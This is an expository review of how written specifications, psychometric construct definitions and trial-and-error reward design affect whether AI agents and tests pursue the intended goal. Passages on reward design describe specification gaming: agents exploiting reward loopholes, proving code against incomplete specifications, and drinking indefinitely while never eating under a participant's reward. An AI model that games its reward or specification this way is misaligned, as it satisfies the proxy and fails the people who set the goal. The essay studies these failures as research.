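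In a separate exercise, only 56% of the agent's own formal specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was to describe some of the required behaviour correctly and omit the rest. With an incomplete specification S, an agent can prove that its code meets S without having achieved the requirement R. Newer models may write better specifications, but a proof still can't show that S captures what the person meant.

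The supplied specifications also had an unfair advantage. The software that built them had access to the correct fix and the hidden tests, and the specifications indicated which parts of the program to change. Ma and colleagues screened them for clues to the fix and found that knowing where to make changes, on its own, raised the pass rate from 85.0% to 88.2%, less than half of the improvement from the full specifications. Most of the benefit seems to come from an accurate description of the intended behaviour, which somebody still has to supply.

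An agent can sometimes supply that description itself if it can discover the facts. In *SpecFirst* (2026), Chen, Chang and colleagues asked agents to recreate 200 command-line programs from their documentation and a working copy whose code the agents couldn't read. In the ordinary set-up, one agent explored the program and wrote the code. In the alternative, one agent explored it and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the code from that specification.

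| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, specification first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |

The agents that wrote specifications also explored more thoroughly, so the gain may come from the extra exploration as much as from the document. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget wouldn't have helped the single agents, which all stopped long before reaching their limit. But they didn't test how a single agent would do if it had to keep exploring before it could write code. In 52% of the 50 failed tests they examined, the specification was right but the code didn't follow it, and in 40% the specification was incomplete, wrong or too vague.

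On easier tasks, thinking before coding may be enough without a written specification. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small study in which models wrote single functions. They succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first and 95% when they only reasoned about awkward cases first. On a harder banking program, a weaker model scored 23.8% with or without a specification in the same prompt. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification and then started afresh from it. However, this last result rests on very few runs, and the model had an extra attempt.

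The same study tested whether specifications help people find errors. Five experienced developers each reviewed one AI-written banking service with a detailed specification and another without one. They found 53% of the known errors with the specification and 52% without it, and took 48 minutes with it and 27 without it. With the specification, they could link 81% of their findings to a particular rule. Without it, they had no rules to cite, so they linked none.

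This small result counts somewhat against the idea that a written target exposes errors. One possible explanation is that experienced developers already know that a bank transfer shouldn't create money. A specification might help more when the intended behaviour is less obvious, as with a reward for good care or a test of honesty. Even in the banking study, the specification let reviewers show that a behaviour was wrong when they would otherwise have wondered whether somebody had intended it.

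Evidence from working projects is weaker. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications in 114 repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded changes in the third of repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in the third with the worst. But the two groups had similar numbers of bugs per thousand lines of code, at 0.235 and 0.248. The best-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 for the worst-specified, so larger and better-organised teams could account for much of the difference in bug fixes. Claudino and colleagues present these associations as hypotheses for others to test.

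Most of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed felt that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. The researchers estimated that 78% of specifications in a sample of active projects included details of how to build the software, contrary to the guidance in the most widely used tools. Such details can help an agent, but they make it harder for a reviewer to distinguish what the customer wants from how a developer happened to provide it.

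### The agile objection

Agile methods, which became popular around 2000, have teams deliver working software in short cycles and adjust it as they learn. Their supporters argue that customers often don't know what they want until they try something, so a long specification commits the team to early guesses and soon goes out of date. Coding agents strengthen this argument by making it easy to build a version and look at it. *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes some teams that give capable agents very little structure and others that prefer detailed specifications.

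Agarwal and colleagues' study supports part of this objection. The practitioners' intentions kept developing as they built, and most skipped specifications for small changes. In the sample of active projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded change. Many of these files were records of finished work and needed no updates, but some practitioners discarded specifications because they expected them to become outdated.

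Agile teams also state what they want before building it, but in smaller pieces. Test-driven development, for example, is a core practice of Extreme Programming, an agile method. Teams can also update a specification along with the code and use tests to keep the two in agreement, which *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls "spec-anchored" development.

Separating the requirements (R), domain knowledge (K) and specification (S) helps a team decide how much to write at the start. Passengers will want the lift to stop level with the floor whichever motor the engineers choose, so R can be short and fairly stable while S changes often. K is harder to get right without testing, so the team can list its main assumptions and build an early version to check the doubtful ones, for example by trying an aircraft's brakes on a wet runway.

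## From construct definition to test in psychometrics

An engineer can time how long drivers take to get through a junction, but psychologists cannot directly observe how sociable, anxious or intelligent someone is, so they have to justify a test score without checking it against the trait itself. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a well-developed method for turning a written definition into a test. Psychologists have also compared tests that began with definitions against tests that began with data, and these comparisons provide some of the most direct evidence on whether writing the definition first leads to better measures.

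### Defining the construct

Cronbach and Meehl give the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They use "construct validation" to mean defending the claim that a test measures a construct, such as sociability, when no single observation can settle the question.

Suppose a university housing office wants to offer sociable students places in shared flats and give other students single rooms. It might start from this definition:

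> Sociability is the degree to which a person seeks out and enjoys other people's company when they could be alone. It does not include talkativeness, popularity, a wish to lead or ease with strangers.

The second sentence sets boundaries, because similar constructs are easy to confuse. Shy people, for instance, can badly want company. Jonathan Cheek and Arnold Buss gave students separate questionnaires on shyness and sociability in 1981 and found a correlation of only about −0.3, where −1 would make the two exact opposites. Rossiter (2002), writing about marketing research, would also have the office specify who is judging, since students may rate their own sociability differently than a flatmate would.

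Cronbach and Meehl want all this in writing because psychologists need a shared definition to disagree usefully about a test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't.

A definition also has to make predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour a nomological network. For the housing office, part of it might look like this:

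| Other variable | Expected relation to the sociability score |
|---|---|
| Friends' ratings of the student's sociability | Clearly positive |
| Free evenings spent in company | Clearly positive |
| Membership of social clubs | Members score higher on average, with a lot of overlap |
| Shyness | Moderately negative |
| Wish to lead | Weakly positive |
| Skill at arithmetic | None |

The overlap in the third row is deliberate. People join clubs for many reasons, so a test that separated members from non-members perfectly would be measuring membership rather than the construct. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about intelligence tests for schoolchildren. They expect older children to do better, but would distrust a question whose answers correlated 0.95 with age.

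### Writing and selecting the items

The next step is to write items, the individual questions or statements that make up a test. Simms (2008), in *Classical and Modern Methods of Psychological Scale Construction*, recommends writing more items than the test needs and covering every aspect of the construct that any serious theory includes. Test developers can later use statistics to find and remove bad items, but they can't use statistics to add good items missing from the pool.

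Some wording problems are easy to catch with a definition at hand. Simms gives the example "My outgoing nature would make me a good salesperson", which a sociable person with no talent for selling can't answer sensibly. Using the word "worry" makes almost any item partly a measure of anxiety. The items also need to cover the full range of the construct. Only the least sociable students would disagree with "I enjoy seeing a close friend", and only the most sociable would agree with "I would like company every evening of the week". Traditional selection methods tend to discard extreme items like these because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

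The office then tries the items on a few hundred students and calculates how each one correlates with the rest of the scale and with a scale for something else. Here are some invented results:

| Item | Correlation with the other sociability items | Correlation with a wish to lead |
|---|---|---|
| I make plans to see people most weekends | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| I spend most free evenings alone (scored in reverse) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
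| I usually decide what my friends do together | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| I feel happier after an evening with friends | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The third item should go, since it measures leading more than wanting company. The fourth is harder to decide on. A purely statistical rule would drop it too, but its correlation may be low only because most of the other items are about what students do and this one is about how they feel. The definition includes "seeks out and enjoys", so dropping the item would narrow the test to half of the construct. *Methods for questionnaire design* (2019) describes a similar case, and notes that people who build tests from an explicit theory would normally reconsider the other items. Someone who had started without a definition would have less reason to hesitate before dropping the fourth item.

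Statistics can also make two constructs look like one. Revelle and Garner, in *Measurement*, analyse ten questions about household tasks. Answers about ironing, sewing on buttons and similar chores correlate with each other, as do answers about repairs, changing fuses and similar jobs, but the two groups are almost unrelated. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of a scale's internal consistency, is 0.77 for the ten items, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a single scale.

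### Checking the score against the definition

Validation then tests the predictions in the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

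More evidence can distinguish between the two interpretations. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other groups. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Ambition should have been related to both, so these near-zero correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the positive ones do.

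They also show how to put rough limits on validity. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and the definition of creativity excludes knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. The calculation depends on the definition, because someone who thought creativity included knowledge would have no reason to subtract the 16%.

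One of their checks is closely relevant to reward functions. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher scores reflect a real change. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training an AI system on a proxy is a far more intensive kind of coaching, and it would be informative to check whether the system's performance also improves elsewhere.

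However, a failed prediction doesn't show where the error is. If two tests of the same construct disagree, either test could be wrong, or the definition could be. The original standard may also be less accurate than the test it was used to check. Alfred Binet's intelligence test first gained acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about the child, psychologists would look for an explanation in the child's study habits or the teachers' biases. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to thermometers, which people first trusted because they roughly matched the sense of touch. A written definition likewise has to be firm enough for researchers to reject a bad test, but they should be willing to revise it if a good test shows that it is wrong.

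### Evidence-centred design and validity arguments

Two later frameworks turn this reasoning into procedures. Robert Mislevy and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, developed evidence-centred design around the turn of the century, mainly for educational tests. The designer answers three questions in order:

1. What do we want to be able to claim about a person?
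2. What behaviour would be evidence for that claim?
3. What tasks would give people a chance to show that behaviour?

The housing office wants to claim that a student seeks and enjoys company. Good evidence would be that the student chooses company when being alone is just as easy, and is glad of it afterwards. Going to a compulsory residents' meeting wouldn't count. A suitable task might be a two-week diary in which students record what they chose to do each free evening and how much they enjoyed it. The designer also specifies how to score the diary and combine it with other evidence. Someone who began with the task might have noticed that the university already logs when students enter the common room, and used that.

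Michael Kane, who also worked in educational testing, starts instead with how someone wants to use a score. The test's developers write out every inference that leads from a person's answers to the final decision, then look for evidence on the weakest ones.

| Inference | In the housing example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers give a fair score | Students who want a single room exaggerate how much they like being alone |
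| Generalisation | Other items or another week would give a similar score | Everyone fills in the diary during exams |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects how sociable students are in everyday life | Students describe the person they would like to be |
| Decision | High scorers should live in shared flats | Sociable students prefer to go out and come home to a quiet room |

The inference in the last row can fail even if the test measures sociability perfectly. The care-management programmes had a similar gap, since the sickest patients aren't necessarily those who benefit most. Someone can challenge one of Kane's inferences without rejecting the whole test, just as they can challenge the domain knowledge in a requirements argument without rejecting the whole argument.

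### Choosing items because they predict something

The main alternative, criterion keying, skips the definition. The developer gives a large, varied set of items to two groups known to differ and keeps the items that separate them. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley used this method in the 1940s to build the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used test of mental health. For its depression scale, they compared the answers of depressed patients with those of a "normal" group. Simms explains that an item's content did not matter as long as the groups answered it differently.

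The approach can turn up useful items that nobody would have written from a definition. It also calls for a different sort of scale. If two items each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and a correlation of *s* with each other, the correlation between their sum and the outcome is

2*r* / √(2 + 2*s*)

With *r* = 0.3, two near-duplicate items with *s* = 0.8 reach 0.32, hardly better than either one alone, while two unrelated items with *s* = 0 reach 0.42. The best predictor is therefore a mixture of items with little in common, but a scale for a single construct usually needs items that correlate with each other. *Methods for questionnaire design* treats this as a trade-off in which improving either prediction or consistency among items tends to reduce the other.

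This mixture makes the score hard to interpret. Hathaway and McKinley's team derived the MMPI's Pd scale from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Cronbach and Meehl list some of the people later found to score high on it: hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and nurses whose supervisors described them as "not shy". Clinicians who knew the test could have guessed most of these results, which suggests that they had a rough theory of the construct in their heads, though they had to work it out after the scale existed.

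A criterion-keyed test also inherits any fault in its criterion. The care-management software was in effect keyed to medical spending, and it predicted spending well. Revelle and Garner add that tests built this way needed a new validation study for every new outcome, and those studies produced little cumulative knowledge.

### Direct comparisons

In most head-to-head studies, tests with these drawbacks were still about as accurate as tests that start from definitions.

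Hase and Goldberg ran the best-known early comparison of methods for building test scales in 1967. They built several sets of scales from the items of an existing personality test, the California Psychological Inventory (CPI). They selected the items for each set by one of four methods: theory, judgment of the items' content, criterion keying, or factor analysis, which is a statistical method for finding groups of correlated items. They then used each set to predict 13 outcomes for female university students. Scales from all four methods did about equally well, and better than scales of randomly chosen items.

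*Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories* (Burisch, 1978) replicated a later version of this work with 138 students, using peer ratings on 21 traits as the standard. Again, the construction method made very little difference to validity, but the scales that began with definitions were considerably shorter and took much less effort to build.

Other researchers asked how much expertise the definition-first approach needs. The psychologist Douglas Jackson had argued in 1971 that untrained people could write better scales than criterion keying produced. Ashton and Goldberg tested this in 1973 by asking 15 graduate students in psychology and 15 lay people to write scales for traits such as sociability, then comparing the results with peer ratings. The amateurs' scales compared well with those of the CPI, whose developers had relied heavily on criterion keying, and the most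 reliable amateur scales did particularly well. Jackson then had 22 undergraduates write items and reported in 1975 that their scales were more valid than the matching CPI scales. The amateurs had worked for a few hours from a description of each trait, while the CPI scales had taken years of data collection.

How developers choose items to measure a concept still matters. *Comparative validity of a prototype scale construction strategy* (Broughton, 1981) tested six methods of choosing items on 234 university fraternity members, with 21 outcomes that included peer ratings and grades. The most successful was the prototype method, in which the developer keeps the items that people judge to be the clearest examples of a trait. It significantly outperformed the ordinary rational method, in which items only have to look relevant to an expert.

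In the largest study, however, *A Comparison of Three Strategies for Scale Construction* (Garb, Wood and Fiedler, 2011), scales based on how well items had predicted the outcome did best, followed by scales based on factor analysis and then scales based on clinicians' opinions. The study used 65 items from a mental health questionnaire to predict which of 203,595 US Air Force trainees would be discharged early for mental health or behavioural reasons within four years.

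These results are compatible because the studies were done under different conditions. Garb and colleagues wanted to predict a specific event and had a record of whether it happened to each person in an enormous sample, so a definition could add little. Criterion keying needs plenty of data because it otherwise picks up items that separate the groups by chance, so it was much less suited to samples of one or two hundred students. If the Air Force had wanted to know about trainees' mental health, discharge would have been only a proxy, since it also depends on who seeks help and what commanders tolerate.

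### What the comparisons say about writing first

Burisch's finding about effort is probably the most useful one for someone choosing a proxy. Measures built from a definition were as good as the alternatives and took less effort to make. There is much less support for the stronger claim that starting from a definition makes measures more accurate.

The studies are a fairly weak test of that idea, though. Hase and Goldberg, Burisch, Broughton, and Garb and colleagues each had every method select items from a single pool. Psychologists had already written those items with particular traits or problems in mind, so even the data-first methods benefited from that thinking. A definition probably matters most when people decide what to ask, and a shared pool removes that stage from the comparison.

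Ashton and Goldberg's study and Jackson's did include it, but their standard favoured the amateurs, because someone who writes items for "sociability" and someone who rates a friend's "sociability" both work from the everyday meaning of the word. The CPI's developers had been aiming partly at other outcomes. None of these studies asked one group to write a definition first and another to write items without one, which would be the cleanest test.

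With 138 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.44. Averaging over 21 traits reduces this uncertainty, but moderate differences between methods on any one trait could easily go unnoticed.

Findings about self-reported traits also may not extend far to other measures. People know a good deal about their own sociability, have ordinary words for it and can usually answer a direct question about it. The same isn't true of a patient's future need for care or a language model's honesty. Students in a research study also have little to gain from a high score. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people's answers changed when they were told to "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth". An obvious item such as "I enjoy company" works well when people are told to be truthful but badly when they are told to look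 good, and a reward function always operates in something like the second situation.

*Methods for questionnaire design* suggests that its most theory-driven methods are useful only when researchers already know a lot about the construct. Otherwise, expert judgement or exploratory data may be better starting points, and a detailed definition could give a guess more authority than it deserves. According to Simms, purely rational construction assumes that the theory is right, while purely empirical construction often yields scales whose items don't fit together. Most psychometricians therefore now combine the two, defining the construct first and then using data to check the definition.

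### Borsboom's objection

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden criticized the theory behind this procedure in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account, validity doesn't depend on fitting a network of correlations.

Suppose the housing test's scores really reflect how much students want others to think of them as popular. Such students might join clubs, fill their evenings and persuade their friends that they are sociable. Most of the expected correlations would then appear even though the test was measuring the wrong thing. Networks in psychology are also usually so loose, with correlations described only as "clearly positive" or "weakly positive", that many different attributes could fit the same one.

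Borsboom and colleagues would rather see a theory of how the attribute produces the answers. Their example is a test of reasoning in which children see weights on a balance beam and predict which side will go down. Younger children tend to count only the weights, while older ones start to consider distance from the centre. Each rule leads to a particular pattern of right and wrong answers, so a child's mistakes show which rule they are using. This is more convincing evidence than most correlations with other variables could be.

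Cronbach and Meehl could accept much of this. They thought one of the best informal ways to learn what a test measures was to watch how people arrive at their answers, and gave the example of a mathematics test on which many mistakes came from misreading the question. They also insisted that "rationalization is not construct validation". The disagreement is more about what validity is than about which evidence to collect, and a designer can write down both the expected correlations and the expected process.

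The causal definition also suits some targets badly. Sociability might cause someone to accept invitations, but quality of life is arguably made up of good health, friendships and a decent income rather than a cause of them. For a composite like this, the designer has to decide what belongs in it and with what weight, and asking whether the attribute causes the score doesn't help. Many things people want from AI systems, such as usefulness, look more like composites than like sociability.

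### Changes that nobody reports

Validating a test carefully does little good if researchers alter it afterwards. Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried collected evidence of this in their 2020 paper *Measurement Schmeasurement*. They use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about whether a study measured what it was supposed to, especially when the researchers don't disclose them.

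One of their examples is a laboratory test of aggression. Participants believe they are playing a reaction-time game against someone else, and the winner of each round sets the volume and duration of a noise blast that the loser hears. Researchers can calculate the aggression score from the volume, the duration or their product, and can use the first round, every round or only the rounds after a loss. Malte Elson catalogued about 130 publications that used the test and found more than 150 ways of calculating the score. Elson and colleagues had earlier shown that the choice of scoring method could change a study's results.

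Ordinary questionnaires allow similar freedom. A researcher who has ten sociability items and is willing to drop up to two of them can calculate 56 scores (one with every item, 10 with one missing and 45 with two missing). If the researcher publishes only the most favourable score, readers cannot tell that the others existed. This is one form of the flexible data analysis that preregistration is meant to prevent.

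Scales labelled as measuring the same thing can also differ greatly. Fried compared seven common depression questionnaires in 2017 and counted 52 different symptoms among them, 40% of which appeared in only one questionnaire. Two studies of "depression" may therefore have measured rather different things, even if both used their questionnaires unaltered.

Some researchers doubt that the consequences are severe. In 2019, Courtland Hyatt and colleagues compared ways of scoring laboratory aggression tests and found that the scores' links with personality traits varied only slightly. Different scores from the same test usually correlate with one another, so 150 scoring methods give fewer than 150 independent chances of a lucky result. Some changes also improve a test. A question about parties may need rewriting for older people, and an item that half the participants misunderstood should probably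 be removed.

Flake and Fried mainly recommend disclosure, and they don't assume bad faith. They ask researchers to state what the construct is, why they chose the measure, how they calculated the score, and whether they modified an existing scale or made one up for the study. They accept that a fully disclosed measure can still be bad. But a reader who has the definition and a list of changes can at least judge whether dropping an item removed a flaw or part of the construct.

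## How reward functions are designed by trial and error

People who design reward functions tend to start with a rough guess and change it until the agent behaves well, whereas psychologists usually define a construct before they write a test for it. In one experiment, researchers watched people design reward functions by trial and error for a task with a simple, stated goal, which let them count how many of the finished ones were wrong.

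### Guess, train, watch, adjust

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describes the usual practice in four steps:

1. Write a candidate reward function.
2. Pick a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train an agent.
4. If the agent behaves badly, change the reward and repeat.

Designers rarely reward only the task metric, the measure of success they care about, because it often gives an agent too little to learn from. A robot that gets a point only for opening a door may never open one by accident, and so never learn what earns the point. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the handle, a practice called reward shaping. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this, writing that designers should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

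Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to design their most recent one. The researchers also asked how the practitioners wrote the first version, allowing several answers. Fifteen relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 used a reward that someone else had written, and only 10 specified a performance objective for the task.

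Researchers working on self-driving cars also design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning. Eight of the papers explained how their rewards were designed, and all eight had used trial and error. At least 13 used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

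Trial and error does catch some mistakes. Seven of the 24 practitioners had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that the designers may have already noticed and removed them.

Their main objection is that the reward is supposed to define the problem, so a designer who adjusts it until an algorithm succeeds may be changing the problem to suit the solution. They accept trial and error in two situations. A designer can freely tune shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, and can change the true reward if watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of good performance. Most designers combine both kinds of reward in one function, which makes it hard to tell whether a change is helping the agent learn or redefining success. Of the driving papers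 that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, none described separating shaping rewards from the true reward.

### An experiment with a known goal

To study the consequences, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world they adapted from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Participants came from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed an in-depth class on it.

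The world is a small grid with some internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water is in another. The agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step, but it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

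A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. For example, [0, 0, 1, 1] gives the agent 0 when it is hungry and thirsty, 0 when it is only hungry, 1 when it is only thirsty and 1 when it is neither. This reward function is identical to the task metric, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

Participants read instructions, reproduced in the study's appendix, that began with the goal, "to teach an agent to eat as much as possible", and explained the rules and the random corners. As each agent trained, participants saw a graph of the task metric next to a graph of the total reward from their own reward function. They had about 55 minutes to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

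The researchers then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved the highest possible score on the task metric. This tests the reward separately from the learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when the food and water were as close together as possible, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were as far apart as possible. The researchers shrank the grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle, but 8 of the other 18 still submitted rewards that failed in the hardest layout.

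### Why one agent never eats

One participant, P23, wrote the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. With this reward, an agent can collect 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty without ever going near the food. The reward looks sensible because the agent gets the most when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and loses a little when it is both.

Suppose the agent stays at the water and drinks. On average, it has ten steps without thirst for every step with it, so its average reward per step is

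(10 × 0.5 − 0.05) ÷ 11 = 0.45

Now suppose it travels between the water and the food, which are nine steps apart in the hardest layout of P23's grid. A successful round trip has four parts:

- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.5 = 4.5
- Ten meals on average, the last of which leaves it thirsty: 9 × 1 + 0.5 = 9.5
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−0.05) = −0.45
- One drink: 0.5

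The total is 14.05 over 29 steps, or 0.48 per step, which is slightly better than staying at the water. But the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty only 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time. Otherwise it has to turn back, and these failed trips average only about 0.2 per step. Across all trips, the average falls to 0.39 per step.

| Layout | Behaviour | Average reward per step | Steps without hunger, out of 200 |
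|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (3 steps apart) | Stay at the water | 0.45 | 0 |
| Easiest (3 steps apart) | Travel to the food | 0.62 | About 106 |
| Hardest (9 steps apart) | Stay at the water | 0.45 | 0 |
| Hardest (9 steps apart) | Travel to the food | 0.39 | About 45 |

In the hardest layout, the agent therefore earns the most reward by drinking for all 200 steps, and it scores zero on the task metric. These figures are long-run averages that ignore discounting, which would make distant food even less attractive. They match the researchers' finding that P23's reward works when the food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. If the task metric were the reward, staying at the water would earn nothing, so any trip with a chance of reaching the food would be better.

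### Scoring states by how good they look

P23's numbers make sense as grades for each situation. Booth and colleagues analysed what participants said as they worked and found that 83% chose their rewards this way. P25, for example, gave the highest score to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both. P25 also judged that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry", and ended up with [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Under this reward, the best behaviour is to keep drinking indefinitely.

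The mistake is to set rewards by judging each moment separately, when the agent is maximising the total. A mediocre state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may yield more total reward than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Like the designer of the boat that circled for checkpoints, both participants rewarded a means (here, quenching thirst) whether or not the agent achieved the end.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of them, P23, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". Even so, P23 gave that state a reward of 0.5.

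Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on their reading of the transcripts, and don't report separate failure rates for people who graded states and people who didn't. Grading states is risky but doesn't always lead to an invalid reward, since the totals imply that at least 9 of the 25 people who did it still wrote a reward that worked in the hardest layout.

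### Shaping that the task did not need

Participants could have entered [0, 0, 1, 1] and moved on to choosing an algorithm. Instead, 97% added shaping.

They had some reason to, since many algorithms learn this task faster with a shaped reward, and participants were competing for a small bonus based on their agent's cumulative performance. People who have worked on harder tasks also learn to expect trouble from a reward that seldom changes. But the researchers' own tests suggest that the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], would have been a good choice. Of the 107 rewards tested, all written by participants at some point, it was the best for two of the available algorithms.

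In a larger test with a simpler algorithm at its standard settings, the best of 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the task metric shifted and rescaled, with one value for every hungry state and a higher value for every state without hunger. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, these changes don't affect which behaviour is best.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

The researchers designed the larger test to study overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it works better than an alternative in the setting where the designer tried it, but worse across the wider range of settings where someone might use it. They built the 5,196 rewards from nine values for each of the four numbers, leaving out combinations that obviously failed to encode the task. They then trained agents on every reward under different settings and ranked the rewards by the task metric in each one.

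A rank correlation of 1 means that the rewards rank in the same order in two settings, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

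A reward's performance in one setting was therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another. This is partly to be expected for the discount factor, because changing it can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the boat. The learning rate is a cleaner test because it controls only how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. With the reward [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], agents averaged about 39 steps without hunger per episode at the lower learning rate and 14 at the higher one. That comparison used 1,000 training runs at each rate, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The full rankings used only ten runs per reward, so random variation probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

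Participants' choices showed a similar pattern. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person's final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. For instance, with one algorithm, agents trained on a reward that P20 had dropped averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while agents trained on the reward P20 submitted averaged 0.2.

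This is a broad definition of overfitting. "Clearly" meant a difference of only four steps per 200-step episode, and someone who had tried four rewards had nine chances to exceed that threshold. The researchers also didn't check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have just chosen a bad reward. Under a stricter definition that compared averages across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

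Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Designers could then change the second version for each algorithm and still judge every agent by the first.

### What the stated goal contributed

The goal was fixed, written down and visible on a graph throughout the session, yet 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that did not encode it in every layout. A clear goal was therefore not enough to prevent the error, even though participants had only four numbers to choose. The graph was of limited help because it showed only the layout in which the agent was training, so someone who mostly drew easy layouts could have seen good scores from a faulty reward.

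The stated goal did let the researchers detect the errors. They could calculate the best behaviour under P23's reward, measure it against the goal and see that it scored zero. Without the goal, they could not have identified staying at the water as an error.

The experiment can't show whether stating the goal made errors less common, because everyone received the same goal and there was no comparison group. People who had only a vague idea of what they wanted might have done much worse. Participants also didn't write the goal themselves, which may matter if the benefit comes from working out what to write. The experiment used only one task, an artificial one with an exact measure of success, which most real projects lack. Researchers who work on inverse reward design go further and treat any reward a person writes as only a clue to what that person wants.

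### Checking a reward against the target

A later study in the same world did have a control condition. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards, most of them written by Booth's participants. Everyone first saw a ranking of 12 agent runs, with video clips. The ranking was presented as a domain expert's but came from the task metric.

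In the control condition, participants saw only the two rewards, though they could look back at the ranking. In another condition, they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Twelve runs make 66 pairs. A reward that puts 60 pairs in the expert's order and 6 in the opposite order would score (60 − 6) ÷ 66 = 0.82.

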